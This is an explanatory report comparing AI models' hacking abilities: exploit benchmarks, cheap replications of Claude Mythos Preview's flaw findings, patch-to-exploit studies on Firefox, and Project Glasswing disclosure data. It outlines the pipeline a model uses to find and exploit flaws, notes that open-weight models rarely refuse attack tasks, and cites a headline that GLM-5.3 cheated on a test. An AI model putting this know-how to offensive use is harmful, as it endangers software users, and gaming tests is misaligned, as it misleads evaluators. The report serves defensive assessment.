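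| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Exploit tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Exploit tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

The ExploitBench score is more than twice GLM-5.2's score in either government test. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits was more than double the previous model's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

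Anthropic researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, and thought it had reached the level of Mythos Preview in this important respect (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. On a second, internal set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed on all of them.

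Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in how governments treat open-weight models. But Z.ai's own figures support the same conclusion. Z.ai reported 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview.

CAISI put GLM-5.3's overall lag in hacking at about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, while Epoch AI put it at six to seven. Four months before GLM-5.3 was April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but six or seven months before was January or February, when no closed model on the market could write exploits nearly as well.

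Both could be roughly right about different skills. The results that put GLM-5.3 closest to Mythos Preview come from ExploitBench, which covers only one piece of software, the V8 JavaScript engine used in Chrome. Epoch AI's index combines many tests. GLM-5.3's skill is not confined to V8, though, since it could also attack Firefox in an Epoch AI experiment.

### Tests by security companies

Private firms' results range from a large gap to none at all. The length of the task explains much of this.

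Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, built two simulated company networks. In the easier scenario, the model had to break into a network through a public website. In the harder one, it had to compromise one company to reach another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved partners can use, achieved 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which summarises a WIRED story from November 2026.

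In the harder scenario, which required moving from one network into another, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek's achieved 21 (68%). The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* gives the overall figures as averages of the two scenarios. If that is correct, DeepSeek's model scored slightly higher in the easier one, about 78% to 75%, and OpenAI's entire lead came from the harder one, though two scenarios are very few.

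The gap was much wider in tests by Irregular, a security firm whose scenarios require a model to plan a long attack and recover from mistakes. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reported that leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios in separate tests, although the scenarios were not identical. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, released eight months before GLM-5.3.

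Open-weight models are getting better at hacking. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 could keep track of a long attack through repeated setbacks. GLM-5.2 had often finished scouting the target or made an early break-in, but had not solved any challenges in the same suite. On a harder set, both models did useful vulnerability research, but neither produced a confirmed result.

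At the other extreme, the Israeli firm A Security found open-weight models ahead. It built new web applications, which none of the models could have seen in training, with 14 planted vulnerabilities each, and gave every model the same 100 leads to follow up. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the vulnerabilities in every run, and GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%, a difference of one vulnerability out of 14, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. A Security did not test any Anthropic models, and following up a lead is a short task.

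Irregular's results show why that precaution is useful. It tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had deliberately added to open-source programs. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original program can more easily spot the changes, an advantage it would not have with a company's private software. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memorisation inflates the scores of both downloadable and closed models and could make the lag between them look longer or shorter.

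CAISI found a similar problem with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The developer's report presented the model as competitive with the American frontier, but CAISI said it did worse on some tests the report had left out, including CAISI's hacking puzzles. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that CAISI put the model about eight months behind overall. AISI had put it only five months behind in hacking, based on narrow tasks.

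### Why long attacks and finished exploits lag further

Models that look almost equal on single steps can be far apart on a long job, as Fogelson and colleagues showed. Suppose a model has the same chance, p, of getting through each of the 32 steps on "The Last Ones", and a single failure ends the attempt. Its chance of completing the attack is

P = p³²

A model needs to succeed on 93% of steps to finish one attempt in ten, as Kimi K3 did, and on 99% to finish seven in ten, as the best closed model did.

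The steps vary in difficulty. A model with a constant 93% chance of completing each step would complete about 12 on average, but Kimi K3 averaged 17. Its chance must have been above 93% on the early steps and below 93% on the later ones, which need more specialist skill.

Writing an exploit is also a chain of dependent steps. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mythos Preview worried Anthropic most because it could turn vulnerabilities into partial exploits and combine those into a complete attack. Kimi K3's 32% score on ExploitBench came entirely from the partial stages. A test that only measures whether a model can find vulnerabilities would miss this difference.

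Extra time also helped the stronger model more. In Z.ai's timed test, Mythos 5 completed 72% more exploit tasks than GLM-5.3 after two hours and 90% more after six. GLM-5.3 had probably solved all the tasks it could, while Mythos 5 was still solving more.

Some of the short lags on narrow tasks come from tests that have become too easy. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that scores were close to the maximum on several of the tests people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview. Newer tests such as ExploitBench revealed a large gap between the two models. GLM-5.3's narrow win over Mythos 5 on CyberGym may be another example, since those two models were 24 points apart on ExploitBench.

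Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in Import AI (2026) that open-weight models sometimes generalise less well to unfamiliar situations than their scores imply. This would fit open-weight models' longer lags on private tests. But AISI says its range results cannot show whether this is right, because a model that stalls might lack the hacking knowledge for the next step or be bad at carrying out a long plan.

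The answer makes a practical difference. A better harness, which anyone can build, might fix poor planning. Missing knowledge would probably require more training.

### Cheap models can try again

A low price can partly make up for low reliability. Vals spent $2 to $3 on each attempt with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's. An attacker could therefore make between five and 23 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance of success, as Kimi K3's result on "The Last Ones" suggests, seven attempts would give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success.

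Ziegler of XBOW, a security firm that tests web applications with AI, told CyberScoop that cheaper models given more time can overtake an expensive one. He said this had not worked half a year earlier because an open model would get lost on a long task.

Using several models can also help. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* describes a test in which V4 Pro and the older GLM-5.1 succeeded on different scenarios. The pair matched Claude Opus 4.7 at a fraction of the cost when scored by the better of their two results on each scenario.

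Repeated attempts work better in a simulation than against a real company, where a failed attempt may alert someone. They are least risky when an attacker can work in private, such as when developing an exploit on their own copy of a program.

### From months to ability

Some researchers measure a model's hacking ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human expert. One study used 291 tasks, with time estimates from ten security professionals, according to *Import AI 452*. The best closed models of early 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert a little over three hours.

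*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that this task length had doubled every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. The open-weight GLM-5 was also 5.7 months behind the leading models, so on that trend it could handle tasks about half as long. The results depend heavily on how many tokens a model may use. When the researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex retry the tasks it had failed with 10 million tokens, its task length rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

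The measured lags in hacking ability come out as follows:

| Tester | Open-weight model | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from 2025 | Internal tests | 6 to 10 |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5 | Length of task | 5.7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | 5 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | "The Last Ones" | More than 7 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | 4 |
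| AISI | GLM-5.2 | "The Last Ones" | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined tests | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Combined tests | About 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Combined tests | 6 to 7 |

As with general ability, a shorter lag in hacking does not have to mean a smaller difference, because the frontier has been moving faster. In November 2025 AISI estimated that hacking ability, measured by task length, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. If the frontier doubles every d months, a lag of m months means that the leaders can handle tasks longer by a factor of

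2^(m/d)

The leaders' advantage was a factor of 1.7 to 2.4 in 2025, based on the older rate and a lag of six to ten months, and 1.8 to 2.8 in 2026, based on the newer rate and a lag of four to seven months. By this rough calculation, their advantage stayed the same or grew slightly even though the lag fell by about a third. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, which would make the advantage larger.

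Defenders can use the lag to estimate how long they have to prepare for an ability that already exists, and the factor to estimate how much stronger their own tools could be than an attacker's if they have access to the best closed models.

### Models that rarely refuse

Safeguards on the open-weight models did little to hinder testing. AISI described its tests as largely unimpeded. GLM-5.3 did not refuse to attack in Irregular's scenarios, nor did Kimi K3 in the joint assessment. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to develop an exploit.

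CAISI measured these lags with the closed models' outer filters switched off, to find out the most the models could do, but the public gets them with the filters on. An approved security team may therefore have tools several months ahead of any open-weight model, while the most useful model available to an attacker without approval may already be an open-weight one.

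## Claude Mythos Preview's security findings repeated with cheaper models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, described some of the software flaws it had found, and said it would not release the model to the public. Within two days AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix flaws, reported that small downloadable models could spot some of the same flaws. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning software, ran similar tests the following week and got much worse results. The main reason is that AISLE gave the models the relevant piece of code, while Semgrep's harder test made them search a whole file for it.

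### What Anthropic reported

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of them, so Anthropic could describe only a few. Security contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

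AISLE and Semgrep later tried to repeat two of Claude Mythos Preview's findings, both in operating systems. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which is known for its security. An attacker could use the flaw to crash a machine over a network. The model had also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD that would let a stranger on the internet take full control of certain file servers, and it built a working exploit for that flaw with no human help after the first request.

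Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws worried Anthropic more than its ability to find them. The company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already good at finding flaws, but it turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in the same test. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer, so these exploits would not have worked against the full browser.

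Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack, and attributed the new ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, which other developers were also pursuing. Carlini and colleagues expected AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but feared that a careless release could help attackers first. Anthropic therefore gave the model to selected companies and open-source developers, so they could start fixing important software before similar models became widely available.

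### From a large program to a working exploit

Anthropic's harness was fairly simple, and it divides the work into steps that are useful for understanding the later tests:

1. **Choosing where to look.** The model rates every file in a program from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. Many copies of the model then work in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the highest-rated.
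2. **Detecting a flaw.** Each copy reads the code and guesses what might go wrong.
3. **Confirming it.** The model runs the program to test its guess. For memory errors, a separate tool detects when the program uses memory it shouldn't, which makes invented flaws easy to rule out. Another copy of the model then judges whether the flaw is real and important.
4. **Building an exploit.** The model tries to turn the flaw into something an attacker could use. Modern systems have several layers of protection, so this often means combining two or more flaws.

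Anthropic ran this process about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for less than $20,000 in total, and got several dozen other findings as well as the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

### AISLE's test on isolated code

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder, tested only the second step in any depth. He gave eight models the function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) that contained the FreeBSD flaw, told them what the function was for and which data came from the network, and asked whether it was secure. Each model had one reply and no tools.

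All eight models found the flaw. The smallest was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, which has 20 billion parameters, uses 3.6 billion of them for each token, and cost $0.11 per million tokens. It fits easily on a gaming graphics card.

The FreeBSD flaw is a common type of mistake, in which a program copies data into a fixed-size space without checking that it fits. The OpenBSD flaw is much subtler, because it depends on two mistakes and on what happens when a number gets too large for the computer to store properly. Fort gave the same eight models the relevant OpenBSD code and graded their answers. The table also shows two tests of whether the models could recognise safe code.

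| Model | OpenBSD flaw | Recognised corrected FreeBSD code as safe | Recognised harmless Java code as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | A+ | 3 of 3 runs | No |
| Kimi K2 | A− | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Gemma 4 31B | B+ | 0 of 1 | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | B− | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | C+ | Not tested | No |
| GPT-OSS-20b | C | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Codestral 2508 | D | 1 of 3 | No |
| Qwen3 32B | F | 2 of 3 | In 3 of 4 runs |

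Only GPT-OSS-120b fully explained the OpenBSD flaw, even though Fort's prompt had hinted at the problem with large numbers. It uses just 5.1 billion parameters per token, but with 120 billion in total it is too big for one gaming graphics card. GPT-OSS-20b, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B do fit on one, but none of them worked out the flaw, and Qwen3 32B described the code as robust.

The Java test used a short program that looks vulnerable but isn't. Fort tried it on more than 25 models and found that some small open-weight ones beat most of the expensive closed ones. This is weak evidence about frontier models in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the test, which AISLE had first run in May 2025, and the program comes from a well-known public set of exercises that was probably in the models' training data.

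### Models that also flagged the corrected code

After Fort published these results, Chase Brower pointed out on X that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability when he gave it the corrected FreeBSD function. Fort then ran six of the models three times on each version. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable code, but reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code.

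GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1 gave largely correct explanations of the real flaw. But they labeled the function vulnerable every time, even when it was safe, so their verdicts didn't help distinguish a vulnerable function from a safe one.

False alarms matter much more when a model has to search a whole program. The central part of FreeBSD has about 35,000 files. Suppose ten of them contained a serious flaw, and a scanner found all ten but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. It would report about 360 files, and about 350 of them would be false alarms.

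### Semgrep's test on whole files

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) made the models do more of the searching by giving them the entire file containing each flaw and a basic request to find the vulnerability. It tested three closed models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two that Semgrep classed as open-source (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus), running each model eight times per file.

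None of the 80 runs produced a complete and correct finding. On the FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 came closest, naming the right function and part of the mechanism in two of its eight runs. On the OpenBSD file, Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned the right function in every run but made it the main finding in only one.

The models did better when Semgrep gave them only the function that contained the flaw. For OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.6-plus each found all three parts of the flaw in one of eight runs, and usually found two. DeepSeek-R1 listed all three parts twice, but in one of those runs it concluded that the code was safe. Gemini missed the flaw every time.

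For FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified part of the mechanism in every run, and Qwen 3.6-plus did so in six of eight. Semgrep gave full marks only if the model also worked out details such as how much data could overflow, and no model did. AISLE would probably have counted many of these runs as successes, so the two companies' FreeBSD results are closer than their headlines suggest when the function is isolated.

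Semgrep argues that models find these flaws reliably only if the prompt describes how the flaw works, and that AISLE's prompts did this. The criticism is fair for OpenBSD, where AISLE's hint pointed directly to the hardest part, but less fair for FreeBSD, where the prompt mostly explained the code's purpose.

Eight runs are also too few to show that a model can't find a flaw. A model that finds a flaw in 10% of runs would miss it in all eight about 43% of the time. Semgrep notes that an open model might be worth running ten times if it costs a tenth as much. Semgrep didn't test Mythos Preview, so nobody knows how often that model would have passed.

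### AISLE's reply: scan everything, then filter

Fort responded to the criticism by arguing that a good system narrows the search before asking a model for a verdict, then filters out the model's mistakes. *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner he built to show this, which examines code without running it. The scanner first prompts a cheap model for a briefing on a file, including details such as where outside data enters. A second prompt asks for flaws and gives examples of common types. The model then reviews each finding sceptically over several rounds, and can search the rest of the program for evidence.

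Fort gave the scanner the whole 1,653-line FreeBSD file, in its vulnerable and corrected versions, and ran each model three times:

| Model | Found the flaw | Did not report it in the corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

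So small models could find the FreeBSD flaw without anyone pointing them to the function. Fort reported no similar success with the OpenBSD flaw. He also expected the scanner to miss most of the 15 vulnerabilities that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

He then ran GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, on all 35,000 files. After filtering, hundreds of findings remained. Fort took the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and examined them with coding assistants. Several were real and previously unreported, including a 26-year-old memory error in networking code, though FreeBSD had not yet decided how serious the error was.

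All of this cost under $100, which Fort contrasts with tens of thousands of dollars for Mythos Preview. But the $20,000 that Anthropic quoted was for OpenBSD, where Mythos Preview found dozens of flaws, including one that Fort's scanner is not known to have found. Fort's figure of under $100 also leaves out the time people spent reviewing the results.

### An outside test on a home computer's budget

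clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* repeated the experiment with two models that each fit on one consumer graphics card, GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma 4 31B. The author, who teaches a paid course on this kind of work, ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 related FreeBSD files rather than just the one with the flaw.

At first both models seemed to fail. Gemma dismissed the flaw, citing a safety check that was not in the code. GPT-OSS-20b flagged the flaw but rated it valid in only one of three review rounds, so the scanner dropped it. But Gemma found the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of that file, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding passed review in 11 of 14 further tries. A single run, whether it succeeds or fails, is therefore a poor guide to what a small model can do.

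False alarms were the bigger problem. Gemma's first run ended with 30 supposedly valid findings, but when the author checked them all by hand, only one was a real defect, and it was unrelated to the famous flaw. Another stage, in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw, cut the list to five. When the author separately gave this stage a correct report of the FreeBSD flaw, it kept the report in all five runs. A person still had to check the remaining findings.

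### Vidoc's test with public closed models

A third company, Vidoc, used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 inside OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. According to *Small open LLMs replicate Claude Mythos bug hunts*, all three runs caught a flaw in how the encryption library Botan checks certificates. Scanning cost less than $30 per file.

Semgrep had tested the same two closed models with a basic prompt and gotten poor results. Vidoc's agent may explain part of the difference, but Botan's flaw may also be easier to find. Vidoc's work shows that people without access to Mythos Preview could repeat some of its discoveries using models already on sale, though not that small models could do so.

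The strongest evidence for small models concerns the fairly simple FreeBSD flaw, which they can recognise in isolated code and, with a suitable harness, often find in a long file. There is no good evidence that they can find the subtler OpenBSD flaw. In AISLE's first study, models suggested ways to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but nobody ran the suggestions. Fort says these experiments do not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw on their own.

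### What the harness supplies and what the model supplies

Changing the harness while keeping the same model helps separate their effects. GPT-OSS-20b never recognised the corrected FreeBSD function as safe when Fort asked it directly, but inside his scanner it did not report the flaw in any of three runs on the corrected file. Part of the change may have come from the scanner's prompts, which did not focus on a single function. clearbluejar's extra stage is a cleaner comparison because it removed 25 of 30 findings with the same model.

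Anthropic has done the opposite, keeping the harness the same and changing the model. It regularly runs its models on about 1,000 open-source projects and grades the worst crash they can cause from 1 to 5, where 5 means taking complete control of the program. In roughly 7,000 runs, Opus 4.6 got no higher than level 3, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten targets. A better harness might have helped Opus, but both models used the same one, so it can't explain the difference between them.

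Together, the tests suggest this division of labour:

| Step | What a harness can supply | What depends more on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | A ranking of files, or enough cheap runs to cover all of them | Little, if the budget covers every file |
| Detecting a flaw | Background on the code, examples, repeated attempts | Seeing how separate mistakes combine |
| Confirming it | Tools that run the program and detect memory errors, further rounds of review | Triggering the flaw, and judging flaws that cause no crash |
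| Building an exploit | A test machine, plenty of time, an automatic check for success | Combining flaws, getting past protections and recovering from failed attempts |

The best open-weight models may now detect security flaws as well as strong closed ones. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* reports a later test on a common type of access-control flaw, in which GLM-5.3 had an F1 score of 23.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 had 23.6%. F1 falls when a model misses flaws or raises false alarms, so neither did very well. GLM-5.3 cost $0.15 per real flaw found, compared with $1.04 for Opus.

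Fort concludes that the system matters more than the model. That is reasonable for a company that wants to find and fix many ordinary flaws cheaply, which is also AISLE's business, but it applies much less well to building exploits. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both more capable models and much better harnesses for the sudden improvement in the AI-generated reports that Firefox's developers received.

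### Turning security fixes into exploits, June and October 2026

Two studies of Firefox tested the final step. Both examined the patch gap, the time between a developer publishing a fix and users receiving it. During that time, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw in the old version, then attack anyone still running that version.

In June, Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview had built exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. In October, Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had successfully attacked all six Firefox releases tested.

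Six out of six sounds better than eight out of 18, but the tests were very different:

| | Anthropic, June | Epoch AI, October |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 |
| Target | Firefox's JavaScript engine by itself | The full browser |
| Browser sandbox | Absent | Present |
| Starting point | One security fix, chosen by the researchers | The release and all public information up to that day |
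| Other flaws allowed | No, the exploit had to fail on the corrected version | Yes |
| Limit | Three attempts per stage, 3 million tokens each | 48 hours per attempt |
| Success | Reading a secret file | A web page that reads a visitor's file and sends it to the attacker |
| Result | 8 of 18 fixes | 6 of 6 releases |

GLM-5.3's task was in some ways harder than Mythos Preview's. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla describes its security fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model first had to work out which changes fixed security flaws. It also had to get past the protections of a complete browser, whereas Mythos Preview only had to take control of one part.

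But GLM-5.3 needed only one way into each release, while Anthropic counted every fix separately. Suppose a release has five security fixes and a model has a one-in-five chance of exploiting each. Its chance of exploiting at least one is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

so a model with a modest success rate per fix can still have a high success rate per release.

The freedom to use other flaws also mattered, because every attack on the most recent releases combined a published fix with another flaw that Mozilla did not yet know about. KIberblick reports that GLM-5.3 rediscovered this flaw in each attempt. The six successes were therefore not independent, since several of them used the same flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Nobody has shown whether the same method would work on that version.

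The price of about $1,000 per release covers only the successful process. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including running preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker would have to do some of that preparation, but could then reuse it for each new release. Anthropic gave no comparable price for Firefox. In a related test on Windows, Mythos Preview built eight exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each, without access to the source code.

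Anthropic's study is better evidence of how much the model matters, because six Claude models attempted the same tasks. They first had to trigger the flaw and crash the program, which Mythos Preview did for 14 of the 18 fixes and Claude Opus 4.8 did for 11. Mythos Preview then built eight working exploits, Opus 4.8 built two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each, and the other two models built none. On Windows, only Mythos Preview completed any exploits.

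Neither study tested both Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, so the studies can't show which model is better. ExploitBench gives a better comparison, and the two models produced nearly equal numbers of complete exploits on it. Epoch AI's study does show that GLM-5.3 can use this skill on a complete, current browser, about half a year after Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release.

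Epoch AI spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome with GLM-5.3, but none succeeded. Its researchers do not think this proves that Chrome is safer. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, information about two known flaws, and Kumari reports that the model combined them into a Chrome exploit in eight hours. This cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's attention. Even the smaller version has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so it is far too big for a gaming graphics card.

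However, anyone can rent these models, and defenders already have little time. In Anthropic's sample, the median fix was public for 19 days before users received it. Firefox and Chrome have since moved to weekly updates, but GLM-5.3's fastest successful attack took about 12 hours. Epoch AI's researchers worry most about routers and phones, whose updates often take weeks or months to arrive.

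## Project Glasswing: what happened when a few firms got a stronger model first

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme is the best evidence so far of what defenders do with a frontier ability that most people lack.

### Who got the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named twelve launch partners: Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations, which it did not name, also got access to the model. Members could use it to search for weaknesses in their own software and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free usage ran out, members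 would pay $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, about three times what Claude Fable 5.2 costs now.

Anthropic already barred companies controlled from China or Russia from using any of its models. Independent researchers, who look for flaws in companies' products and often earn a fee for each flaw they find (a bug bounty), could use only its public models.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most members could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

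Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 came out in August, only two months later, and Anthropic's researchers thought it had reached Mythos Preview's level at building complete exploits. The launch partners, many of whom had started using the model in March, therefore had about five months to prepare before anyone could use this ability without safeguards, while organisations that joined in June had about two months.

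### Comparing firms with and without access

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used public records to measure what the firms did with their early access. A disclosed software flaw usually gets a CVE identifier and an entry in an international list, which gives the date, the affected product and often the finder. Mosk counted the disclosures of the twelve launch partners and of IBM, which joined in May.

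A simple before-and-after count would be misleading, because AI tools were improving for everyone. Mosk therefore compared the 13 firms with 267 Chinese firms that could not join, from October 2025 to September 2026. Suppose a firm with access goes from 30 disclosures a month to 75, while one without goes from 10 to 12. The first has grown 2.5-fold and the second 1.2-fold, so the estimated effect of access is 2.5 ÷ 1.2, or slightly more than a doubling. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. In Mosk's version,

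log(1 + N) = firm's usual level + effect of the month + β × access

N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public that month, and "access" is 1 once the firm has the model and 0 otherwise. Mosk estimated β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. The Glasswing firms had averaged 29 a month before the launch, so the increase is about 36 per firm each month.

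The number of high-impact flaws rose by about 150%, and the number that a stranger could exploit over a network without a password roughly doubled. The increase doesn't seem to have come from an old backlog, since the median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22.

Epoch AI (2026) found a similar surge in a separate count. Notable organisations published about 1,550 serious flaws in June 2026, more than three times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

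### How much of the increase came from access?

The sample has only thirteen firms, and Anthropic chose them for their importance, so they might have pulled ahead of Chinese firms anyway. Mosk found no clear sign of this in the months before access, and he found no effect when he tested a pretend launch date one year earlier. β stayed between 0.69 and 0.87 when he left out any single firm. However, the Chinese firms are much smaller, and the increase fell to about 90% when he kept only the 27 best-known. Adding Russian firms, which contributed only 10 flaws, hardly changed the result.

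China's disclosure rules are another possible problem. Companies there must report flaws to the government within two days, and the law restricts what people can tell foreigners about them. A constant difference in rules would not distort the estimate, but a crackdown in April would. Mosk found no evidence of one. Disclosures of flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 per month before the launch to 193 per month after it, but he could not rule out that the authorities had kept some flaws out of every public database.

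The effect was smaller in a comparison with 26 large firms from other countries, mostly the United States. In that comparison, β was 0.339, an increase of about 40%, and only weakly significant. Mosk had to end the comparison in late May because some of the 26 firms may have joined the project in June. The shorter period probably explains much of the difference, since the effect measured against the Chinese firms was also modest in the first two months and larger later.

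Some of the 26 in Mosk's comparison group may also have had access from the start. One of them is Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, gives Cloudflare as an example of a partner. Mosk could not have identified all the members, because Anthropic did not publish their names. If others in the group were using the model to find and disclose flaws, the true effect is larger than 40%.

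A more serious difficulty is that people outside the firms found many of the additional flaws. The average Glasswing firm's own team went from about 4 published finds a month to 32, but that accounts for only about a third of the total increase. Outside reports tripled, mostly because of people who had no credited finds in 2024. Some of these newcomers were probably using public AI tools on well-known American products and would have done so without Glasswing. The eightfold rise in internal finds is therefore better evidence that access helped than the headline figure of 120%.

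Public disclosures also leave out many of the bugs that companies find. By late May, Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, 400 of them serious. Mosk's data include no disclosed flaws for the company in April or May, and about one a month from June to September. A company can often fix software on its own servers without telling anyone.

### Mozilla's 423 fixes in one month

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April.

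| How the April bugs came to light | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models in the same harness | About 37 |
| Other internal methods, such as bombarding the program with random inputs | About 37 |
| Reports from outside | 41 |

Mythos Preview found nearly three-quarters of the bugs. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, which means ordinary browsing could trigger them. Mozilla does not build exploits to check whether an attacker could use such bugs, and most would need to be combined with others to take over a computer.

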